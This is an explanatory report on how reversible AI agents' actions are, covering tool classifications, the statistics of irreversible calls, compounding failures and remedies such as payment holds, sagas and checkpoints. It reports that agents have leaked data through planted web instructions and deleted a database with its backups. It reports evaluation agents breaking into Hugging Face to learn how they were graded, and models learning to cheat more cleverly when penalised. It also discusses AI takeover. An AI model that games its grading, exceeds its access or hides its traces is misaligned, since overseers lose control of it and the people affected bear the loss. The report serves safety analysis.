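The number of servers with payment tools rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, while public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold. Stein also found a trend towards tools that pay directly in cryptocurrency, which is more worrying than the growth in numbers. The server count leaves out companies' private tools, and an agent that can operate a browser can pay at an ordinary online checkout without any payment tool.

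### The tools on offer

Waghmare and Sufi did classify tools by reversibility. They assigned each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers to one of five classes.

| Class | What it means | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The tool changes nothing outside the agent | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent's side can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | 5.8% |
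| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an equivalent state that the owner accepts, at a limited and predictable cost | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access rights, passwords, availability or physical objects | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | The tool discloses information, destroys something for good or does other harm that nobody can recall or compensate | 115 | 21.5% |

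Leaving out the 333 tools that change nothing, 115 of the remaining 203 are irreversible, or 56.7%.

Some hard-to-recover (R3) tools may also be irreversible from the owner's point of view. Only Railway could restore the volume that PocketOS's agent deleted, and a deletion that needs an outside company's help counts as R3 here. Counting every R3 tool as irreversible would raise the total to 154, or 29% of all tools. That is an upper limit, because a colleague with the right password could reverse some R3 actions.

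Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with AI assistance and describe them as drafts. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. His rating matched the draft label for 75 of the 148.

| Draft label | Tools rated | Same rating | Rated less reversible | Rated more reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| Restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
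| Hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| Irreversible | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

Sufi mostly agreed with the labels at the two ends of the scale, but not with those in the middle. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, he agreed on only one. Some of the disagreements came from how he interpreted the classes, such as whether to assume that an outsider had seen the change. If his ratings were typical of the tools he didn't review, about 31% of all the tools, and about 65% of those that change something, would be irreversible.

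That is weak evidence that the draft is too lenient, because Sufi is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. At least one proposal was wrong. The AI rated a tool that searches a web page as having no effect, but the tool has an option to write the results to a file.

MCP lets developers attach hints to their tools, for example that a tool only reads or that it can destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their own classes and also compared these with their draft labels, and 363 matched. Ten tools they had labelled irreversible carried a read-only hint, so in each case either the label or the hint is wrong. The hints can't mark an action as compensable, so none of the 13 tools labelled compensable matched.

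### Why 0.8% and 56.7% do not conflict

Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of all tool calls, including the many that only read something. The 56.7% is a share of tools. It excludes read-only tools and counts each remaining tool once, however often agents use it.

| Tool | Class | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Search messages | No effect | 90 |
| Read a file | No effect | 70 |
| Edit a file that has a saved copy | Restorable | 38 |
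| Email a customer | Irreversible | 2 |

One of the agent's four tools is irreversible (25%), or one of two (50%) if we exclude the two read-only tools. But only two of its 200 calls are irreversible (1%). A single agent can therefore produce percentages close to all three published figures of 21.5%, 56.7% and 0.8%.

Most of the calls agents make seem to be reads. Waghmare and Sufi examined recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing simulated office work and customer service. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, a rule requiring approval for every write would have applied to 1,895 of 8,761 calls, or 22%. Of the tools they labelled, 38% can change something, but the simulated tasks used different tools, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

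Each tool's label also reflects the most damaging thing the tool can do. A tool that can run any database command gets the class of its most damaging command, although many of the commands an agent sends through it may be harmless. Waghmare and Sufi wrote rules that lower a call's class when its details show that it is safe, as when an agent only previews an edit. Even for an agent that used all 536 tools equally often, fewer than 21.5% of calls would therefore be irreversible.

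### The chance of an irreversible call in a long run

A rate of 0.8% sounds low, but an agent may make hundreds of calls in one run. If each call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that a run of 200 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80, or 80%

The chance is 8% for a run of 10 calls, 33% for 50 calls and 98% for 500. The result is sensitive to the rate. For 200 calls, the chance would be 45% at a rate of 0.3% and 96% at a rate of 1.6%, the alternative rates from the classification example above.

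Irreversible calls are probably not independent of one another, because an agent's job largely determines which calls it makes. A coding agent working on a test machine may have no way to contact anyone, while a customer service agent may send an email in every run. In Waghmare and Sufi's recordings, the write rule would have triggered a request for approval on 5% of calls in travel tasks, 22% in online shopping and 30% in banking, though the banking figure comes from only 27 calls. Irreversible calls also tend to cluster, as when an agent emails 50 customers in a row, or to come at the end of a job, when the agent publishes its work.

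The same average can therefore describe very different sets of 200-call runs.

| How the irreversible calls are spread | Runs containing at least one |
|---|---|
| Every run has the same 0.8% rate | 80% |
| Half the runs have a rate of 1.5%, the other half 0.1% | 57% |
| One run in ten has a rate of 8%, the others none | 10% |
| Every run ends with one or two | 100% |

Anthropic's data cannot show which pattern is closest to the truth, because the company has no reliable way to link separate API calls into runs. Its sample also gives long runs more weight. For example, if a coding agent makes 300 reversible calls in one run and a support agent makes 10 calls in another, including one irreversible email to a customer, only 0.3% of the calls are irreversible, but half the runs contain an irreversible call.

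At a rate of 0.8%, 1,000 runs of 200 calls will contain about 1,600 irreversible calls on average, however those calls are spread across the runs. Most will be correct, since an email sent to a customer is usually one that someone wanted sent. If 1% are mistakes, the organisation will make about 16 mistakes that it can't reverse.

Long runs may also get less supervision. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls for the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

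### The reversibility ratio of a task

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose a measure that an organisation can calculate before an agent starts work. They divide actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, in their usage, change nothing outside the agent. Reversible ones have an exact inverse, such as creating a file and then deleting it. Compensable ones have no inverse but allow an acceptable repair, such as cancelling a booking for a fee. Irreversible ones have no repair, or only one that costs too much. The reversibility ratio is the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible:

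reversibility ratio = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all available tools

The agent with four tools has a ratio of 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. If we treat Waghmare and Sufi's first two classes as equivalent to idempotent and reversible, their 536 tools have a ratio of 0.68.

Zhai and colleagues developed the ratio to study what happens when users change their minds while an agent is working. A user might ask for an indoor dinner, then switch to an outdoor barbecue after the agent has emailed the guests. A better model can write a better correction but cannot unsend the email. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the only way to reduce this kind of harm is to change the tools or the workflow, for example by leaving irreversible steps until later.

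They also claim that a run of n calls will contain on average at least (1 − ratio) × n actions that are costly or impossible to undo. For the agent with four tools, that would be at least 0.25 × 200, or 50, such actions, but it took only two. The claim would hold if the agent used all its tools equally often, which agents rarely do. The ratio is a better guide to what an agent could do than to how often it will do it. Counting calls instead of tools gives the same agent a ratio of 198 ÷ 200, or 0.99, but an organisation can calculate this only after the agent has worked for a while.

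In one experiment, agents carried out simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as arranging a trip, with ratios from 1.0 down to 0.25. Partway through, the user made a request that conflicted with something the agent had already done. Some agents compensated for everything and started again, which threw away an average of 11.4 earlier actions per run, while others went back only to the first conflicting action and threw away 0.8. Another model scored the results almost equally, at 3.17 and 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.79 for agents that had known about the change from the start. An agent can therefore keep most of its work when only a few steps conflict with a new request. However, the tools were simulated, so no real person had acted on what the agents did, for example by reading an email and making plans around it.

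The percentage also depends heavily on definitions. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, but Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and so do Waghmare and Sufi. If an agent only sends emails, its actions would be 100% compensable or 100% irreversible, depending on the scheme. The reversibility ratio does not reflect this disagreement because it counts compensable and irreversible tools alike. It also does not distinguish a hotel booking that the company can cancel for $20 from a payment that it cannot recover.

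### Weighting by harm

These percentages count a misdirected thank-you note and a misdirected wire transfer equally. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 992 are reversible and would each cost $5 of staff time to fix if wrong. The other eight are irreversible. Seven are emails that would each do $50 of harm if wrong, and one is a $50,000 payment.

| Calls | Number | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
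| Reversible | 992 | $4,960 |
| Emails | 7 | $350 |
| Final payment | 1 | $50,000 |

Only 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, but they account for 91% of the possible harm, nearly all of it from one payment. A single wire likewise made up 88% of the value of Richmond's duplicate payments. To estimate its residual loss, an organisation should therefore add up the value its agent handles through each channel and the amount it could recover, rather than count calls.

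A reversible action can also do more harm than an irreversible one. Anthropic had Claude score the risk and autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. A high autonomy score means the agent seemed to be acting independently rather than following explicit instructions.

| What the agents did | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moved metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
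| Retrieved and displayed patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deployed fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sent meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but a wrong one does little damage. A tool that looks up medical records changes nothing and would count as a perception tool in Stein's scheme, but showing a record to the wrong person could do lasting harm. Developers can often undo a deployed fix by restoring the old version, but customers may be unable to use the application until they do.

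Anthropic intends the scores for comparing actions, so a score of 4.4 does not mean twice the harm of 2.2. The low risk score for cryptocurrency trading is surprising, since blockchain transfers are final, though some of the trades may have been simulated or small. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a rare but dangerous use by one or two companies would not appear.

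Stein estimated the stakes of action tools by matching them to the occupations they support, using a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and money. Most of the tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Finance was the main exception, with more action tools than its high stakes would predict. These ratings may overstate the stakes of the tools themselves, because tools for high-stakes jobs tend to handle the less critical parts. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

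A measure of harm would still need to include reversibility, because a large but fixable mistake may matter less than a smaller permanent one. Waghmare and Sufi recommend using their classes alongside severity assessments and limits on what an agent may do.

### How context changes an action's class

A tool can do something harmless in one call and something irreversible in the next. Waghmare and Sufi's rules classify each call by its details, what has been saved and what the agent has already done.

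| Action | More reversible if | Less reversible if |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file | Software has confirmed that it saved a copy | Nobody saved a copy |
| Run a database command | The command is one that is known only to read | The command changes or deletes rows |
| Open a web page | The agent has read nothing private, or the site is on an approved list | The agent has read private data and the site is not on the list |
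| Close a browser tab | The page saves a draft as the user types | The draft exists only in the tab |

The details of a call can be misleading. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also run a stored function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi's rules therefore look for particular forms known to be safe, rather than for the absence of dangerous words. A call that matches no rule keeps its tool's original class.

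An action's reversibility class also depends on who is acting. If an agent deletes a record that its own account can restore, the deletion may be restorable. If only an administrator can restore the same record from the same backup, the class rises to hard to recover. An agent with fewer permissions can therefore do less damage but may also be less able to repair it.

An organisation can lower the class of some actions by changing these conditions, for example by saving a copy before each edit. Other people's reactions can still complicate a restorable action. If an agent changes a price in an online shop, staff can change it back, but a customer may already have bought at the wrong price.

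The classes are reliable only if a call does what the agent intended. They do not cover faulty tools or commands with unexpected effects, such as the clean-up step that deleted Guillemot's home directory. A correct class can also become wrong when a developer updates the tool or a backup expires.

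## Can a series of reversible steps end in harm that cannot be undone?

Rating each tool call separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. A company may be unable to undo the combined result of its agent's steps even if it could have undone each step immediately. This can happen when an agent reads something private and then contacts an outsider, moves money from a reversible channel to an irreversible one, removes the means of recovery, or makes small errors that build up before anyone checks.

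Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a similar problem with deliberate misuse in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). A fraudster can have a model collect public facts about an employee and then write her a persuasive email. Neither task is harmful in itself, and if a model is asked only for the email, the request doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud.

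### A read followed by a message

Suppose an agent reads a customer list and then opens a web page. Both steps would normally count as having no effect. But requesting a page sends its address to whoever runs the website, and the address can contain text. If hidden instructions have told the agent to put the customers' names in the address, the names end up in a stranger's server log.

This is why Waghmare and Sufi treat a web visit as irreversible once an agent has read private data, unless the site is on an approved list. They tested that rule on their recordings of simulated tasks, including runs in which attackers had planted instructions for the agent. They identified the responsible action in 29 runs where the attack succeeded. Requiring approval for every write would have paused 18 of those actions, and the new rule would have paused all 29. In the runs without an attack, the write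 rule needed 1,895 approvals and the new rule needed only nine more.

All 11 of the extra attacks involved opening web pages. Counting page visits as ordinary reads brought the total back down to 18. The sample is also small. Stopping to ask a person helps only if that person notices the names in the address.

### Money that moves to a final channel

Suppose an agent should send $5,000 by ACH to the company's account at a cryptocurrency exchange, but sends $50,000. The company may reverse a payment in the wrong amount within five banking days. Before anyone notices, the agent buys stablecoins with the whole balance and sends them to a fraudster's address. The company can still request the reversal, but the exchange has already handed over $50,000 in tokens. If the exchange has to return the bank payment, it will claim the money from the company, its customer.

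The ACH deadline is still five banking days, but if the agent sends the tokens ten minutes after the deposit arrives, staff have only ten minutes to catch the error. An instant bank transfer would shorten the window in the same way. Exchanges can keep the window open by making customers wait several days before they withdraw a new deposit.

Two thefts described earlier show how quickly money can move. In the Flow attack, the first assets left the network 31 minutes after the copying began and 84 minutes before the first alert. In the Cetus theft, more than a quarter of the money got away before validators froze the rest. Both attackers had prepared, so these cases are a poor guide to typical thefts. But an agent that already has a bank tool and a cryptocurrency tool needs little preparation. Stein notes that criminals have already manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth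 hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Losing the means of recovery

PocketOS's agent deleted a database and its backups with one request, but an agent can also remove the means of recovery before anyone needs it. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut storage costs, and on Monday the agent changes a setting so that the company keeps backups for two days instead of 30. Staff could change the setting back in a minute, but that night the storage system deletes every copy more than two days old. A week later, staff discover that a faulty import damaged the customer records on the Friday before the change, by which time no clean copy remains.

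The company lost the data because the faulty import and the shorter backup period happened together. Staff could have repaired the import with 30 days of backups, and the shorter period would have done no harm on its own. A reviewer who looked at either change alone would probably have approved it.

Backups preserve the earlier state, but an agent can remove the authority to restore it. For example, while tidying up old accounts, it might delete the only administrator account that could restore the database. It can also delay detection by filtering alert emails into a folder nobody reads. The filter is easy to remove, but problems that went unnoticed in the meantime may be hard to undo.

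### Errors that build up before anyone checks

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. Suppose an agent makes two payments a minute, day and night, with a cap of $200 each, and staff check them once a day. All the figures in this example are invented. The agent makes 2,880 payments between checks, so the most that can go wrong is:

2 payments × 1,440 minutes × $200 = $576,000

The company can reduce this exposure by checking more often or by limiting the total it spends. The limit has to leave room for genuine payments. If these average $40, the company spends $115,200 on an ordinary day and $4,800 in an ordinary hour, so it might set a limit of $120,000 a day or $6,000 an hour.

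| Controls, in addition to the $200 cap | Most that can go wrong before a check |
|---|---|
| One check a day | $576,000 |
| One check a day and a $120,000 daily limit | $120,000 |
| One check an hour | $24,000 |
| One check an hour and a $6,000 hourly limit | $6,000 |

A total limit can also reveal a fault. If the agent starts paying $200 every time, it reaches the daily limit after five hours, and the blocked payments alert staff long before the daily check. Genuine suppliers go unpaid until staff fix the fault, but the company can pay them late.

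Payment limits don't help if the amounts look normal. If a fraudster changes the bank details on every invoice, the agent pays out the usual $115,200 in a day without reaching the limit. Hourly checks would cut that loss to $4,800 if the checker compares the bank details with earlier ones.

The likely loss depends on whether the errors are isolated. If 0.5% of payments go wrong at random, the company makes about 14 wrong payments a day, worth less than $3,000 even at the cap. If instead a fault makes every payment wrong once it starts, and it is equally likely to start at any time of day, the average loss at the cap is $288,000.

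Reviewing every payment made in one day takes 24 hours at 30 seconds each. Reviewing a random sample of 50 takes 25 minutes. The sample is almost certain to include a wrong payment if 10% of payments are wrong, but has only a 22% chance of including one if 0.5% are wrong. Sampling is therefore good at finding faults that affect many payments, which cause the largest losses here.

Frequent checks matter most on channels where payments are final. If the company checks once a day and recovers 95% of its wrong payments, it could lose up to $28,800 of the $576,000. If it checks every hour, it could lose up to $24,000 before it stops the agent, even if it recovers nothing.

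### When many copies make the same error

Many companies build their agents on the same few models. Stein points out that a fault in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it, so one bad update could cause failures at many companies at once. The people who correct errors may then have far more work than usual.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a European bank can process 200 recall requests a day and normally receives 150. A model update makes the agents of 1,000 customers each pay ten suppliers twice on the same day. All the customers notice that evening and ask for recalls. The bank now has 10,000 extra requests and room for 50 a day, so it needs 200 working days to clear them. Under the rules for instant euro payments, it has ten banking days to request a recall for a duplicate, so it can send only 500 of the requests, or 5%, in time.

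The bank could write a program to send the requests, but the suppliers' banks would still have to deal with 10,000 suppliers. Many suppliers would refund the money anyway, as they would for a single duplicate.

Large numbers of errors are much easier to correct when one organisation has authority over all of them. Bithumb corrected the balances of 695 customers in its own database, and GitHub could restore thousands of repositories after Anthropic narrowed its takedown request. Identical errors are also easier to diagnose, because once one company finds the cause, others can check for it. The model's developer can withdraw the bad update, which prevents new errors but does not repair the old ones.

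Agents can also cause harm together through actions that are individually correct. Stein describes a possible "agent bank run", in which financial agents withdraw their customers' deposits at the same time. Any customer could put the money back the next day, but the bank might have failed by then. Stein considers such risks mostly theoretical so far. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss. They regard that concentration of control as a bigger problem than the accident, and recommend decentralisation.

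### The case for ordinary controls and resilience

Researchers disagree about whether correction can also protect society from the most severe harms, such as AI systems taking control from people. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for ordinary organisational controls and resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that some failures would allow no second attempt.

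Kapoor and Narayanan's case rests partly on their expectation that organisations will trust a system with important tasks only after it has proved itself on minor ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it control of anything dangerous.

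They also expect existing controls to limit the damage from a faulty system. Companies already restrict access to what each job requires, audit important decisions and use circuit breakers that stop a process when it crosses a safety threshold. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds an idea from software design, which is to make state-changing actions reversible so that people keep meaningful control of automated systems.

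Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions, with disastrous results. Kapoor and Narayanan call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then resolved the uncertainty.

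In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, count this incident in favour of their view, because the behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. They argue that known control methods would have prevented it.

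Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and testing. The last mistake considerably weakens the argument from gradual adoption, since a system can escape from a test before any customer has adopted it. Gradual adoption also does not slow down criminals, who can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

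Critics raise the more basic objection that a system may behave well in minor tasks because it cannot yet get away with anything else. Kapoor and Narayanan regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect it. But Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety at the US government's main AI agency, describes evidence that correction can fail. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If that is common, fixing small failures could make later ones harder to see. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the claim that control is enough without alignment, which means making the AI's own aims match what people want.

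### The case that some failures allow no second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares start from two main premises, that current training methods cannot reliably give an AI the aims its developers intend and that developers will eventually build a system capable of defeating humanity. On the first, Soares explained in Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026) that training rewards whatever helps a system solve problems, which can include cheating and accumulating resources. He says today's systems are safe only because they would fail if they tried to defeat humanity, and that once they could succeed, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

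Yudkowsky compares the problem to a space probe in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). Engineers can't physically repair a probe after launch. They can build in an antenna for software updates, but the antenna helps only while it and the equipment it depends on still work. Likewise, a shutdown procedure for an AI system helps only if the system has not disabled it.

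Christiano made the best-known reply to this argument in an earlier essay, quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*. He accused Yudkowsky of confusing the need to succeed on the first critical try with an inability to learn anything beforehand, and he expected researchers to learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures. A commenter on *The Problem* estimates that three years of work on near-human systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. This is one person's judgement, but it shows that someone can accept a final critical try and still think practice improves the odds.

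Others respond that experience with weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* contrasts a stage when people can observe failures and learn from them with a later stage when "failure kills the observer". Even if capabilities improve smoothly, safety methods developed in the earlier stage have to work in the later one without a trial under the same conditions.

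Christiano is now very worried. In his 2026 lectures he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Kapoor and Narayanan's reading of the break-in is compatible with his. People discovered the break-in in time to respond, but that is weak evidence that they would do so with agents that try harder to avoid discovery.

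### Where reversibility bears on the dispute

Reversibility bears on Kapoor and Narayanan's premise that society can recover from failures and on Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that some failures would leave nobody to recover. In the formula for residual loss, the recovery rate is zero if a failure destroys everyone who could correct it, however quickly they detect it. Reversibility has no bearing on whether AI systems will acquire harmful aims or how capable they will become.

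Many severe harms cannot be undone but can still be contained. If a cyberattack cuts the power to a city's hospitals, nobody can bring back the patients who die, but engineers can restore the power and protect other cities. Resilience includes this kind of containment, so Kapoor and Narayanan's approach is stronger against such disasters than the word "correction" might suggest.

The dispute is mainly about failures that destroy the means of recovery, as happened on a small scale when the agent shortened the backup period. Past successful corrections can't settle it, because in cases such as Bithumb's, PocketOS's and Citibank's, somebody outside the reach of the failure was able to repair it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a failure that would leave nobody outside its reach.

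The policies each side favours also differ in how easily governments could reverse them. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend cautiously promoting open models, which anyone can download, because competition and wide access to defensive tools make society more resilient. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise policymakers to be ready to change course. But a government that changed course could only stop new releases, since people would already have copies of the old models.

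According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate, verifiable global halt to large-scale AI development. Governments could lift the halt later if the danger proved exaggerated. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that restrictions tend to escalate, though their examples are mixed. The United States eventually withdrew its export controls on encryption software, whereas the surveillance that followed the terrorist use of dynamite kept growing. A halt would also delay whatever benefits AI would have brought, and lifting it would not help people who had died waiting for a new medicine.

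## What can be done about actions that cannot be undone?

Few organisations that use AI agents have to plan for a failure that nobody survives, but many have to plan for an agent wiring money to the wrong supplier or emailing the wrong customer. They can delay these actions, require a person's approval, or arrange the agent's work so that a failed job has few lasting effects. They can also limit the harm each action could do.

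### Waiting before an action becomes final

An agent can save an email to a customer as a draft, which staff can rewrite or delete. Only sending the email is irreversible. However, someone has to read each draft, and the customer waits until they do.

Software can also send the draft after a delay unless somebody cancels it. Gmail lets users cancel an email for up to 30 seconds, which is long enough for a person who spots the wrong name in the address line a second or two after clicking send. The delay hardly helps with an agent's email if nobody is watching the agent.

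The delay therefore has to last until somebody looks. Suppose an agent queues payments at a steady rate around the clock and staff review the queue at nine each morning. With a six-hour hold, only the quarter of payments queued after 3 am are still waiting at nine. A 12-hour hold lets staff see half of the payments in time, and a 24-hour hold lets them see all of them. A longer hold helps only if staff look again or other evidence turns up.

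Holding an invoice payment often costs nothing, because many suppliers allow 30 days to pay. But some offer 2% off for payment within 10 days, which is worth $10 on a $500 invoice. If 0.5% of these payments are wrong, a hold prevents an average loss of at most $2.50 per payment. A hold that misses the discount therefore costs at least four times what it saves, while a one-day hold early in the 10 days costs nothing.

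A company can also pay into escrow, where the seller can see the money but not spend it until the buyer has checked the goods. This suits a seller who won't ship without proof of payment. The seller still has to wait, as does a careful recipient of reversible tokens. Whichever arrangement the parties choose, an honest recipient can't safely use the money for about as long as the reversal window lasts.

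Staged release carries out a small part of an action first and delays the rest. An agent that has to email 10,000 customers about a price change can email 100, wait two hours for complaints and then email the other 9,900. If customers complain that the price is wrong, 100 people have received it instead of 10,000. A small first stage can miss rarer faults. If the email is wrong only for the 1 in 500 customers with old contracts, there is an 18% chance that the first 100 include such a customer, and that customer would also have to notice the error and complain.

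### The UK power to hold suspicious payments

UK law gives banks a reversal window for suspected fraud. They must normally deliver a domestic payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let a bank hold a sterling payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that a third party has defrauded the customer, and it must need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and is liable for any resulting interest or charges.

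A hold preserves finality, because the payment has not yet left the bank and the recipient can rely on it once it arrives. But the recipient has to wait for the money, and a house buyer whose genuine deposit is held could miss the completion date. Holds also depend on the bank learning something new within four days. Victims of romance scams still trust the recipient, so a hold helps them only if the bank's call changes their minds.

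A bank's power to hold payments it suspects are fraudulent would help with some agents' mistakes but not others. If a forged invoice deceives an agent, the bank may suspect fraud and hold the payment. It can't use the power to stop an agent from paying a genuine supplier twice, because that isn't fraud. When the bank calls the company about a suspicious payment, the call should reach an employee who can check with the supplier, because an agent that believed the invoice would probably confirm the payment.

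### Sagas

A database transaction either completes in full or has no effect. If a bank's program takes $100 from one account and crashes before adding it to another, the database cancels the withdrawal. To do this, the database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends. Locks work for transactions that last milliseconds but not for booking a trip that takes an hour to arrange, and no airline would let another company lock its seats for that long.

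Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, computer scientists at Princeton University, proposed an alternative in *Sagas* (1987). A saga divides a long job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating step. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating steps for the completed steps in reverse order.

Suppose an agent is booking a trip, with invented prices:

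| Step | Price | Compensating step | Cost of compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the flight | $400 | Cancel the flight | $50 |
| Book the hotel | $300 | Cancel the hotel | $20 |
| Hire a car | $150 | Cancel the car | $0 |

If there are no cars left, the agent cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller has no trip and has lost $70. The agent cancels in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave a discount to passengers on that flight, cancelling the flight first could leave the traveller owing the full room price.

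The order of the original steps also affects the cost. If cars are unavailable 20% of the time, trying the car last costs an average of $14 per trip in cancellation fees. Trying it first avoids those fees, because there is nothing to cancel if no car is available. The agent should buy a non-refundable concert ticket last, so that no later step can fail and leave the traveller with a useless ticket. Zhai and colleagues also suggest that developers add cancellation functions to their services, so that fewer steps have to wait until the end. If a trip includes two non-refundable tickets, only one can come last, so the agent needs one seller to reserve a ticket for free while it buys the other.

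Sagas have three weaknesses that matter for agents. Other people can see the unfinished work, so another traveller may find the flight full and book elsewhere an hour before the agent cancels its seat. A compensating step can also fail, for example because the hotel's website is down. The program then has to retry it and must avoid issuing the same refund twice. Finally, a saga responds only to steps that fail. If the agent books 5 June instead of 6 June, every step succeeds and the program undoes nothing until somebody notices the date.

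### Applying sagas and checkpoints to agents

*SagaLLM* (2025), by Chang and Geng, adapts the saga to groups of agents that plan and carry out a job together. A language model writes the compensating steps while planning the work, and the system runs them in reverse order if something fails. The system also checks the agents' output separately and records what they have agreed, since earlier constraints can get lost in long conversations. The checks are important because a model can make the same kinds of mistakes in a compensating step as in the original step.

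Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version of the basic pattern in *POLAR*, using six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average scores for completing the task correctly rose in seven of the 18 combinations of model and business and fell in 11. Many of the differences were small, and Kang and colleagues warn that their version is an adaptation, so the result is only weak evidence about SagaLLM itself.

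STRATUS, a system by Chen and colleagues, uses agents to repair faults in cloud services. It treats each attempted repair as a transaction and keeps a list of the actions in it. If a measure of the service's health shows that the repair made things worse, an "undo agent" reverses the actions. This deals with the saga's third weakness, because a step that succeeds can still trigger a reversal. But it works only if the measure captures the harm, and a repair that exposed customer data might leave the measure unchanged.

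Chen and colleagues report success rates at least 1.5 times those of earlier agents in tests on two sets of simulated faults. A review of the field, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), found that the evidence for practices like these comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, so how well they work in live services is less certain.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns an agent to an earlier point in its work. The system saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision, recording the agent's conversation and the files in its working folder. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a short summary of what it tried. The system restores the files and the conversation and adds the summary, so the agent knows which approach has already failed.

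Zhuang and colleagues tested rewinding on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. Without rewinding, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7%. With rewinding, both models completed more tasks than with any alternative, including starting again with notes from earlier attempts. Another alternative had a second model reject actions it classified as unsafe, and GPT-5.4 completed far fewer tasks that way than with no safeguard. These agents therefore seem to have made more progress with recovery than with prevention, although the study measured completed work, not avoided harm.

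An agent may not realise that it is stuck. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a reviewer, also a language model, that checks progress at intervals, and more often when the work looks shaky. The agent can only request a rollback, and the reviewer may refuse. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. It also separates lessons that remain true after a rollback from claims that the rollback makes false. If an agent unlocks a door and then rolls back, "the key opens the door" is still true but "the door is open" is not.

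AgentRewind can restore only the files in the working folder. Zhuang and colleagues state that it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the agent emails a customer at step 12 and then rewinds to step 10, the customer still has the email. A saga could send a correction, but she might already have cancelled her order because of the first email.

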